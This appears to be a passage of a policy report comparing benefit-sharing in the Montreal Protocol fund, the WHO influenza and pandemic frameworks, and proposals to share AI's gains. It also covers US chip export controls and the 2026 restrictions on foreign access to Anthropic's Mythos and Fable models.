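Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, under which rich countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

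A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person a year could delay its cuts for ten years if it stayed below that level. The parties also undertook to "facilitate" both access to substitutes and aid to pay for them. Article IV of the NPT used the same weak verb, and neither treaty named a sum.

India and China refused to join on these terms. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) explains why. Both governments thought that developed countries should pay to solve the problem, because they had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 per cent of the CFCs. China had twelve CFC factories by 1989 and India had four. Indian officials also feared that their industries would depend on substitutes that only Western companies could make.

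The two countries used only a small fraction of the world's CFCs, but their refusal threatened the scheme. They had about two billion people, and at 0.3 kilograms per person they could have used 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the world produced in 1986. Rich countries could therefore have closed all their own CFC factories and still lost much of the benefit.

### The London Amendment

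The parties to the Montreal Protocol met in London in June 1990 to tighten its limits and change the terms for developing countries. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, told them that the Protocol could not be meaningful without incentives for the large countries still outside it (Ozone Secretariat, *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1990). The amendment they adopted set up a fund, linked compliance to payment, and revised the ban on trade with non-members (Ozone Secretariat, *Annex II*, 1990).

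Under the new Article 10, rich countries pay into a Multilateral Fund that must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance. An incremental cost is the extra expense of giving up the chemical. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $1 million on a new production line anyway, and a line without CFCs costs $3 million, the fund owes it $2 million. Donors' shares follow the United Nations scale of assessments, and the money must be additional to their other aid. Developing and developed countries hold equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and any decision put to a vote needs a majority of each group.

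Under Article 5(5), developing countries' capacity to comply, and their compliance itself, "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the promised finance and technology transfer. A country that cannot meet a limit because the help was inadequate may notify the Secretariat, and the other parties must consider the case at their next meeting. Until that meeting, they may not start non-compliance proceedings against it.

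Under the ozone treaty, a country cannot simply stop complying when a payment is late. It must first take "all practicable steps", and the parties decide what happens next. But a developing country can use the donors' failure as a recognised defence. Article IV of the NPT provides no such defence, so a state that received no nuclear help was still fully bound not to make a bomb. Developing countries do not seem to have given the formal notice under the ozone treaty, although they could cite the treaty's wording in every negotiation over the fund's budget.

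Members also had to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in January 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in January 1993. They had to extend the import ban to a list of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member was exempt if it showed that it kept to the limits. A country outside the NPT could still buy a safeguarded reactor, as India did at Tarapur, but a country that ignored the ozone limits could lose its foreign supplies and its export markets.

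### What persuaded India and China

On the last day of the London meeting, India's delegate said that the original terms had discriminated against developing countries but that the amended text met many of their concerns. She and the Chinese delegate promised to recommend it to their governments. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The donors had tied part of the money to that decision. Britain, for example, offered at least $9 million, and $15 million if other major consumers joined. The fund was to have as much as $240 million in its first three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990).

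India got less than it wanted on technology. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told Western governments to sell the technology or change their laws or patent rights. According to The Hindu, India tried to make technology transfer mandatory, but China softened its position and the provision failed. Article 10A instead requires members to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions". Private companies owned the patents and could still set the price. In the 1990s an Indian producer was reportedly quoted about $25 million for the process to make one common substitute.

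Pfluger concludes that side payments were the main reason China and India joined, along with the threat of trade sanctions. China had growing exports and wanted to modernise its factories at other countries' expense. India saw less to gain because its users were mostly small firms that officials could hardly find. It joined partly to avoid sanctions. The payments and the trade ban applied at the same time, so nobody can say how well either would have worked alone. Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Egypt had joined on the original terms, which suggests some developing countries would have taken part without the fund.

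The money could be seen as a fair share of the burden or as only an inducement. In London, delegates from several rich countries accepted that polluters should pay, which is an argument from fairness. The representative of a major potential donor agreed to the programme but warned that it should not become a precedent. On either view, the developing countries, unlike the landlord's tenant, obtained a written entitlement and half the votes on how to spend the money.

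### What the fund paid for

The budgets that the Multilateral Fund lists for 1991 to 2026 add up to $6.2 billion, but this counts some money twice because unspent funds go into the next budget. The 2024–2026 budget of $965 million, for example, included about $429 million from earlier dues and other sources, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*. New contributions since 1991 are probably nearer $5 billion. For 2024, donors agreed to pay $175.2 million, far more than the €91.2 million that IAEA members paid into their technical cooperation fund that year.

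By the end of 1992 France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were behind on their first dues and unwilling to pledge more, according to Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. Lawyers disagreed over whether a donor that failed to pay had breached the treaty. The parties still agreed a budget of $510 million for 1994–1996, more than three times the first, and for the next 27 years no three-year budget fell below $450 million.

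Chinese enterprises received more than $1 billion, over a third of the total, according to Dialogue Earth. The money paid for new production lines, training for repair technicians, and national offices that licensed imports. Developing countries had to end nearly all their use of CFCs by 2010, and almost all of them did. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out worldwide. Every UN member state has joined. Because CFCs stay in the air for decades, scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until the 2060s.

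The fund's recent record is weaker. In 2016 the parties extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in cooling equipment and do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. Their expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). When the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, they agreed on a budget of $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money. The new money comes to $120 million a year, almost a third less than in 2024–2026.

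The package covers between 41 and 57 per cent of the panel's estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate. The current text in the Secretariat's *Article 5* shows that Article 5(5) also applies to HFCs, so the shortfall could have legal effects. Most developing countries must make their first HFC cut, of 10 per cent, in 2029. A government that misses it could cite the Kigali budget, and the parties would have to decide whether the money was enough.

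### CFC-11 from China

The payments did not prevent a serious breach. Makers of insulating foam used the chemical CFC-11 to blow bubbles in plastic. Members had reported almost no production since 2010, so the amount in the air should have been falling steadily. In 2018 the American atmospheric chemist Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about a quarter and traced the increase to eastern Asia.

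The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to estimate that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year than before 2013. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide increase. The Chinese government acknowledged illegal production on a smaller scale and tightened its inspections. By 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to their earlier level.

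China had accepted $150 million from the fund in 1999 to close its CFC production. The money compensated the factories that officials knew about, but it gave no incentive to a small workshop that opened later and could save money by buying an illegal chemical. Article 5(5) protects developing countries from donors who do not pay, but members need inspection and independent measurement to protect donors from recipients who take the money and do not comply. In this case, the air samples exposed the problem that national reports had missed.

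The parties have a similar problem with HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas and a by-product of making another coolant. Scientists find larger amounts in the air than governments report emitting. The parties discussed this gap at Kigali, but agreed only to encourage the voluntary sharing of measurements and ask for more analysis.

### Why Indonesia stopped sharing viruses

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. Since 1952 national laboratories have sent samples to a network that WHO coordinates. Its specialist centres study them and prepare strains suitable for vaccines. For decades the centres gave these strains to companies without charge. The countries that supplied the samples received advice and test results, but no right to any vaccine.

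H5N1, a bird influenza, began infecting people in Indonesia in 2005 and had killed more than 60 there by early 2007, more than in any other country. The virus did not spread easily between people, but health officials feared that it might start to, and governments were buying vaccine in case it did. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without her government's consent. Indonesia could not expect to afford such a vaccine, and in a pandemic richer countries would already have reserved the supply. The government stopped sending virus samples abroad, citing the sovereignty over genetic resources that the Convention on Biological Diversity recognises.

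The refusal angered many scientists. Without Indonesian samples, WHO's laboratories could not tell whether the virus was becoming more contagious or resistant to drugs. In a 2008 newspaper article, the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke and the journalist Laurie Garrett called the idea of sovereignty over a virus dangerous, since an outbreak that scientists missed could kill people everywhere, including in Indonesia. Withholding samples did create that risk, but Indonesia had no comparable means of making others negotiate.

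Its fears about supply also proved justified. When a new influenza virus caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries had already contracted for most of the vaccine. WHO eventually distributed 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, most of them after the worst was over.

### The 2011 influenza framework

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, after four years of negotiation. It is a resolution, so it does not bind states as a treaty would, but its main promises are in contracts that bind the companies that sign them.

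The framework covers influenza viruses with the potential to cause a human pandemic, but not seasonal strains. One standard contract governs the transfer of samples from national laboratories into WHO's network and between the network's laboratories. A company or institute outside the network must sign a separate contract with WHO before receiving any material. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a list of six. For example, it can donate at least 10 per cent of the pandemic vaccine it makes, or reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices. It can also make similar promises about antiviral drugs, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. WHO can vary the percentage between 5 and 20.

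GSK, the British drug company, agreed in 2012 to donate 7.5 per cent of its pandemic vaccine and reserve another 2.5 per cent at affordable prices. The percentages apply to vaccine as it leaves the production line, so WHO would not have to wait until rich customers had been supplied. By the late 2010s WHO estimated that its contracts would give it about 400 million doses. If each person needed two, that would protect 200 million people, about one in forty of the world's population. This would be enough for health workers in poorer countries but not for the general population there.

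Companies also pay WHO a yearly sum equal to half the running costs of the laboratory network. WHO put those costs at $56.5 million in 2010, so the industry owes about $28 million a year. Most of the money helps countries detect outbreaks and prepare to use vaccines, and WHO keeps the rest for emergencies. WHO had collected about $200 million by 2020. The yearly payments are small compared with the several billion dollars a year that influenza vaccines earn, but companies have paid most of what they owed every year, and they need the network's strains to make their seasonal products.

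As under the Nagoya rules, a company that works from a published genetic sequence may not have to sign anything. WHO's members have discussed this gap for years without closing it.

### COVID-19 vaccines and COVAX

The influenza framework did not apply to the coronavirus that appeared in late 2019. Chinese scientists published its genome in January 2020, and vaccine developers could download it without accepting any conditions. The developers started work within days, which probably saved many lives, but no company owed doses to China or anyone else in return for the data.

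WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX in 2020 to buy vaccines jointly and distribute them fairly. It depended on donors' money and manufacturers' willingness to sell. Rich countries signed their own contracts first and reserved far more doses than they had people. COVAX had also planned to get much of its early supply from the Serum Institute of India, but in spring 2021 the Indian government held back exports during a severe wave of infections.

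COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half that number. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters in rich countries. When COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories. It was by far the largest vaccine donation scheme in history and supplied most of the COVID-19 vaccine that many of the poorest countries received, but many doses arrived after most people had already been infected.

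### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, partly to avoid repeating this. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. This is about twice the usual influenza percentage and covers many more diseases. The members left the details of how companies would take part to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026).

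WHO member states missed their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026, and gave themselves another year. The Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* describes the main dispute. The terms it reports would require countries to share pathogens and sequence data quickly, but companies and other users would not have to sign enforceable contracts with WHO. Developed countries also want to let people use the sequences anonymously, but then WHO would not know which companies owed vaccine in return.

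The case for easy access is stronger here than it was for cosmetics or seeds. Registration could delay researchers in the first days of an outbreak, and some might avoid the official databases. But users can accept a standard contract in advance, as makers of influenza vaccine already do. After what happened in 2021, developing countries would be unwise to give up the condition in return for a general promise of fairness.

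Negotiators also disagree over which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, that a note in the draft raises the possibility of leaving out influenza viruses, which already have their own framework. Delegates told the group that the September talks were calm and that they saw no reason to rush.

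*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the annex talks in November. She had co-chaired the negotiations on the agreement. On 13 November, after two more weeks of meetings, the members repeated that they meant to finish by the May 2027 assembly (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). As of December 2026 the annex was unfinished and the 20 per cent share was not binding.

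### Does the condition explain the delivery?

The ozone fund and the influenza contracts have produced steadier payments than Article IV or the Cali Fund. Making duties depend on payment is a plausible reason for this, but only because developing countries had something that the other side needed and could not easily get elsewhere. A vaccine maker needs a sample of the influenza strain behind an outbreak and cannot substitute another strain, whereas a drug company can replace one plant with another. No rich country could protect its own ozone layer while China and India expanded their use of CFCs.

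Ozone was also an unusually easy problem. Cheap substitutes for CFCs became available quickly, and consumers did not care which gas cooled their refrigerators. A few large chemical companies made most of the CFCs and expected to profit from selling the replacements. The preamble to the London Amendment describes the necessary funds as "predictable", but a government asked to give up an entire technology could rarely assume the same. Pfluger argues that these features make the treaty a poor model for cutting greenhouse gases. Anyone planning to use the treaty's design for AI would first have to show that a substitute exists.

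The donors' own interests may explain the payments just as well as the condition does. People in rich countries at high latitudes face a high risk of skin cancer, so by paying to close a factory in Asia, donors were partly protecting themselves. The fall in contributions in 2026 fits this explanation, because the ozone-depleting substances are nearly gone and the new money is mainly for climate protection, which many donors value less. Article 5(5) applies to both purposes, but the donors still cut their contributions.

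For influenza, companies have paid the yearly contribution, but no pandemic has tested the vaccine reserve since the framework began. The contracts bind manufacturers but not the governments of the countries where their factories are. In a severe pandemic, a government could forbid exports until it had vaccinated its own people, as India's did in 2021, and WHO could not then get its 10 per cent of the output out of the country.

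## 2018 to 2026: offers to share the benefits of AI

Companies and researchers have proposed ways to share the gains of AI since 2018. Governments have turned none of these proposals into a treaty, so, unlike the ozone fund, they have no accounts to check. But since 2022 the United States has decided which countries may buy the best AI chips, and in 2026 American companies and officials decided which foreigners could use the most capable models.

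### Promises by companies

In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter whose first principle is "broadly distributed benefits". The company promised to use any influence it gained over highly capable AI for the benefit of all. It asked for nothing in return, but it named no amount and gave nobody a right to a share.

OpenAI made a more definite promise in 2019, when it began to take outside investment. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues noted reports that OpenAI planned to drop this model to attract investors, and that October it did. The non-profit instead received about a quarter of the company's shares, then worth some $130 billion. It would have received more under the cap if profits had become enormous, which was the case the cap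 was meant for. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated over the change, but nobody represented people in other countries.

The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford, was meant to make such promises harder to drop. An AI company would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold, defined as a share of world output. For example, with a threshold of $1 trillion a year, a little under 1 per cent of world output, and a rate of 20 per cent on profits above it, a company that earned $1.5 trillion would pay $100 billion. That is about half of what rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024. A trust or an international body could distribute the money, and the recipients would owe nothing in return.

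Companies risk little by making the promise early, since none has come near such profits and signing would improve their image. The promise is harder to keep when the payment falls due and directors have to justify it to shareholders. Dennis and colleagues found only one company in the AI supply chain, OpenAI, whose structure required it to distribute profits above a threshold, and that structure was about to end. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors may weigh the public good against shareholders' interests, but they do not have to give any profits away.

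### Benefits for states that accept conditions

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed an agreement among states, led by the United States and its democratic allies, whereas the Windfall Clause placed no obligations on governments. Members would regulate their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes and work together to stop non-members from acquiring high-risk systems, mainly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing. The countries that gained most from AI would have to pay for programmes that spread its benefits, especially to members in the Global South. Recipients could choose among cheaper access to models, help in adapting them, computing capacity reserved for running them, training and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and software.

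O'Keefe says benefit-sharing is meant to legitimise the package and compensate states for its burdens. He accepts that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's programmes fell short, and wants future recipients to help write the terms from the start. A recipient could take chips or model files and then leave, so he thinks the benefits must empower states and still be safe if a state defects, but he offers no design that does both. Funding has also been a persistent problem for arms control bodies, and there is no sign that donors will be more generous this time.

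Another weakness is that access to AI chips may give countries little reason to join, since most can already buy them, subject to American rules. If members withheld chips from outsiders, much of the benefit of joining would be escaping a restriction that the members themselves had imposed. O'Keefe notes that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so a cut-off would also hurt firms and hospitals that the safety rules were not meant to affect.

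Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attached a more political condition in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain and limiting rivals' access to chips. The coalition would then offer the benefits to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy, an offer he compared to Atoms for Peace. Rivals would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same terms. In his Atoms for Peace speech, Eisenhower had asked nothing of the countries receiving nuclear material and wanted the donors to give up part of their stockpiles. Amodei's plan would let the donors keep all their capability and require the recipients to support the coalition's strategy, which would be hard for a government that depends on trade with both Washington and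 Beijing.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety", so the safety restriction is part of the definition. It also sets out what countries would need before they could use the benefits.

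One of that framework's main contributors had been sceptical about how such offers would turn out. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that rivalry between the United States and China is turning AI benefits into an instrument of influence, like foreign aid, and that sharing on these terms will probably concentrate power further. They suggest that poorer states look for bargaining power. Their main example is India, because it is the largest open market for technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market.

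### What could be shared

The 2025 report by Dennis and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examines the options in most detail. For development resources, they suggest that states could pool computing power, as European governments pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, or pay for developers in poorer countries to use cloud services. Cloud time is initially cheaper than a data centre, and the giver can adjust or withdraw it, which is an advantage for safety but a drawback for the recipient. Each resource is also of little use without the others. A university with a thousand chips cannot train much without engineers, and only about one in five AI researchers trained in India was still working there in 2022.

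Recipients who get access to finished AI systems don't have to pay to develop their own. But a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025, which over a year is at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do, though customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could also subsidise access, as donors subsidise vaccines, or companies could release models for anyone to download.

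Money could come from company profits, from taxes and larger aid budgets, or from a global fund that owned shares in AI companies. The fund would grow with the companies, so it would have the most to distribute when AI was disrupting other countries' economies most. Rich countries have a poor record on aid. In 2023 only five of 31 donor countries met the UN target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income.

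All three forms depend on electricity and internet connections, but only 37 per cent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues therefore advise donors to begin with digital infrastructure and narrow applications for health and farming, which carry little risk of misuse and are useful even if larger schemes fail.

### Five problems

Benefit-sharing may be redundant, because markets could spread AI without it. This objection is strong for ordinary chatbots but weak for models that companies will not sell to everyone. By the time of the GovAI report, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's free Llama models hundreds of millions of times, and prices were falling quickly. But moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface still cost about $18 a month, or 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia.

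It may also be intractable, since many governments and companies would have to do costly things that no court can make them do. Even willing donors would have to agree on how to divide the money. If 150 states split $1 billion equally, each would get about $6.7 million, or roughly $670 for each person in Tuvalu and half a cent for each person in India. Dividing it by population would give each person less than 15 cents. Tuvalu would then get under $1,500 in total, which is too little to be an incentive.

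Sharing could increase the risks that a safety agreement is supposed to reduce. If more people have powerful systems, more might use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and poorer countries would be the least able to cope with the results. Having more developers at the frontier could also increase the pressure to skip safety tests. A company can cut off a user who reaches its model over the internet, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

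Geopolitics limits the sharing of AI more as AI becomes more important, because governments readily give away a technology of little importance but hesitate once it determines who wins wars or dominates markets. Dennis and colleagues expect leading states to be reluctant to share the resources they regard as strategic.

A leading state can also use benefits to coerce others. It could restrict a technology that trade would otherwise have spread, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions. Or it could share generously at first and threaten to withdraw access once hospitals and ministries relied on it. Dennis and colleagues think that none of the five problems rules out benefit-sharing, but the last two appear to deserve the most weight, given the record since 2025.

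### American chips: quotas, then deals

The United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended them to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy freely. About 120 other countries, including India, Switzerland and Kenya, would each face a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years. For comparison, Elon Musk's company xAI already had about 200,000 chips at a single site in Memphis. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement that aligned its security rules with American ones. This was a clear inducement, but it relaxed a limit that the same rules had introduced.

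The cap never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, and it began making deals with individual governments. That week the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a very large American-supplied data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. It also promised to protect the technology and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. In November the Commerce Department approved the export of the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's leading chips to a state-linked company in the Emirates and the same number to one in Saudi Arabia. Such terms suit rich states with capital to invest but offer nothing to countries that need subsidies.

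Policy towards China, the main target of the controls, changed even faster. In April 2025 Washington blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. In July it reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from Chinese sales. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. A government planning a five-year computing programme could not have relied on any of these rules for a full year.

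### Rival packages from Washington and Beijing

In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote American AI exports. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, models, security and applications, and the government can support those it selects with loans and guarantees. Buyers still pay, but they get finance and an easier route to a licence in return for relying on American suppliers. Earlier support of this kind was very small. Dennis and colleagues report that the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million of finance for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023.

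China frames its offers more in terms of development. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 promised shared benefits and support for infrastructure in poorer countries. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China's accompanying action plan covered infrastructure, training and open models, but committed no sum of money.

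Chinese companies' most useful contribution has probably been their downloadable models, such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, which foreign developers can keep whatever Beijing later decides. China has less to offer in chips because it is short of them itself. Huawei reportedly offered Gulf and South-East Asian buyers only small quantities of older chips in 2025. Both powers share what suits them, and neither has promised an amount that a poor country could plan around.

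### The UN's proposed fund

An advisory body appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a global fund for AI in 2024, and governments asked him for financing options. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he was still asking them for the money. He wanted $3 billion for skills, data, affordable computing power and local AI industries in developing countries, an amount he said was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's yearly revenue.

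The target is about thirty times what members paid into the IAEA's technical cooperation fund for 2024. Contributions would be voluntary, as they are at the IAEA, but each IAEA member has an agreed target share, so everyone can see who has fallen short. A fund without such shares would more closely resemble the Cali Fund. The UN's existing work on AI capacity is mainly training, advice and bringing governments together. This costs little, but it does not give a country the computing power to use what its officials have learned.

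### Who received Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to a dozen American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. By June participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

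Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had access, but most of Europe did not. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to Politico, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The German agency's head, Claudia Plattner, saw the matter as a question of national and European sovereignty. Daniel Privitera, who runs a Berlin non-profit, said Europe had no plan for securing access. By the middle of the month, the EU was negotiating for access, according to The Decoder's *The White House weighs whether Anthropic's Mythos is too valuable*.

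On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* reports that the Financial Times, citing its sources, named fourteen countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and India. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also joined. India is the only one of the fourteen that is not rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

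Most recipients were companies that run banks, power grids or networks, so a government did not necessarily have access when companies in its country did. Japan was an exception. Its government had pressed the United States for access, and the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the government and several financial institutions had obtained it (Jiji Press, 2026, *Японское правительство и банки получили доступ к ИИ-модели Anthropic «Мифос»*).

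Anthropic chose the participants and said that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and in most cases could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet the company's security requirements, and most supplied critical infrastructure to other countries, according to the company's statement in Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*. This is a defensible way to protect the most people with a dangerous tool, but a test based on the number of users favours large systems. The national bank of a country with 10 million people would struggle to pass it, even if the bank's failure would ruin that country.

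### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with its hacking abilities blocked, to the public on 9 June. Three days later the American Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did. His letter, quoted in the Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, covered "any destination worldwide" and applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

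Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic believed the immediate cause of the order was a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It called the order disproportionate, because the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

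Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department based the order on a 2018 export-control law and a rule on military intelligence, and that it had never before treated access to a model as an export. Specialists doubted that it could do so, because users reach a model remotely and nothing crosses the border. The order was a letter to one company, so the foreign users who lost the service had no part in the procedure.

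The industrial-security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco kept access to the earlier preview after the cut-off, but ENISA, which had joined only that month, lost its access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). In a letter dated 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

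The interruption lasted eighteen days, and the stated danger may have been real, but the episode is the clearest evidence so far of what an assurance of access to AI would have to withstand. At Tarapur, the American government took years to stop supplying fuel, Congress debated it in public, and the reactors kept running on the fuel they had. In this case, one official's letter ended access within hours, and users of a remote service have no stockpile.

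Companies can exclude foreign governments without being ordered to. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September and did not let the British institute test it beforehand, although similar American bodies could, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first Anthropic model that the institute had not tested before release. British officials saw a wider protectionist shift among American companies. But the government had little to bargain with beyond its working relationship with Anthropic, and its public reply was mild, stressing that the two still worked closely together.

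The same institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. OpenAI opened Astra's cyber abilities first to participants it had approved for Daybreak, its programme for defenders, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. The White House had reviewed the model under a voluntary process and asked for no changes. In November OpenAI added a specialised model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which defenders also apply for through Daybreak. So only the American and British governments had a recognised role in these releases. The American government could delay them, and the British government could test models when a company agreed.

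### What developing states ask for

Developing countries have asked for more than access to AI. The 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity, which most of them co-sponsored, called for an open, fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, a phrase aimed at export controls. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for the continent's AI, twenty times the UN's target, to pay for their own infrastructure, skills and companies. In July the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, said every country has the right to develop its own AI capacity and write its own rules.

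India made the same case as host of the February 2026 summit. Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted AI designed and developed in India and delivered to the world. His government was already renting about 38,000 chips to researchers and start-ups for around 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. At the summit, the Indian company Sarvam presented a language model it had trained from scratch, with 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model is well below the frontier, but it is useful for Indian languages and foreign officials cannot shut it down.

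Eighty-eight countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. It called for AI's benefits to reach everyone and set out voluntary ways to share tools and computing resources, but it created no binding duty to pay. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He recommended that countries gain sovereignty by buying American technology and running it themselves.

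These governments also want a share in the decisions. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count showing that 118 countries had no part in any of seven major international initiatives on AI governance, and they suggest that sharing governance could itself be a form of benefit-sharing. The General Assembly took a small step in this direction in 2025 by creating a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue open to every member state. It appointed the panel in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

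## Could guaranteed access to AI make a compute halt legitimate to excluded states?

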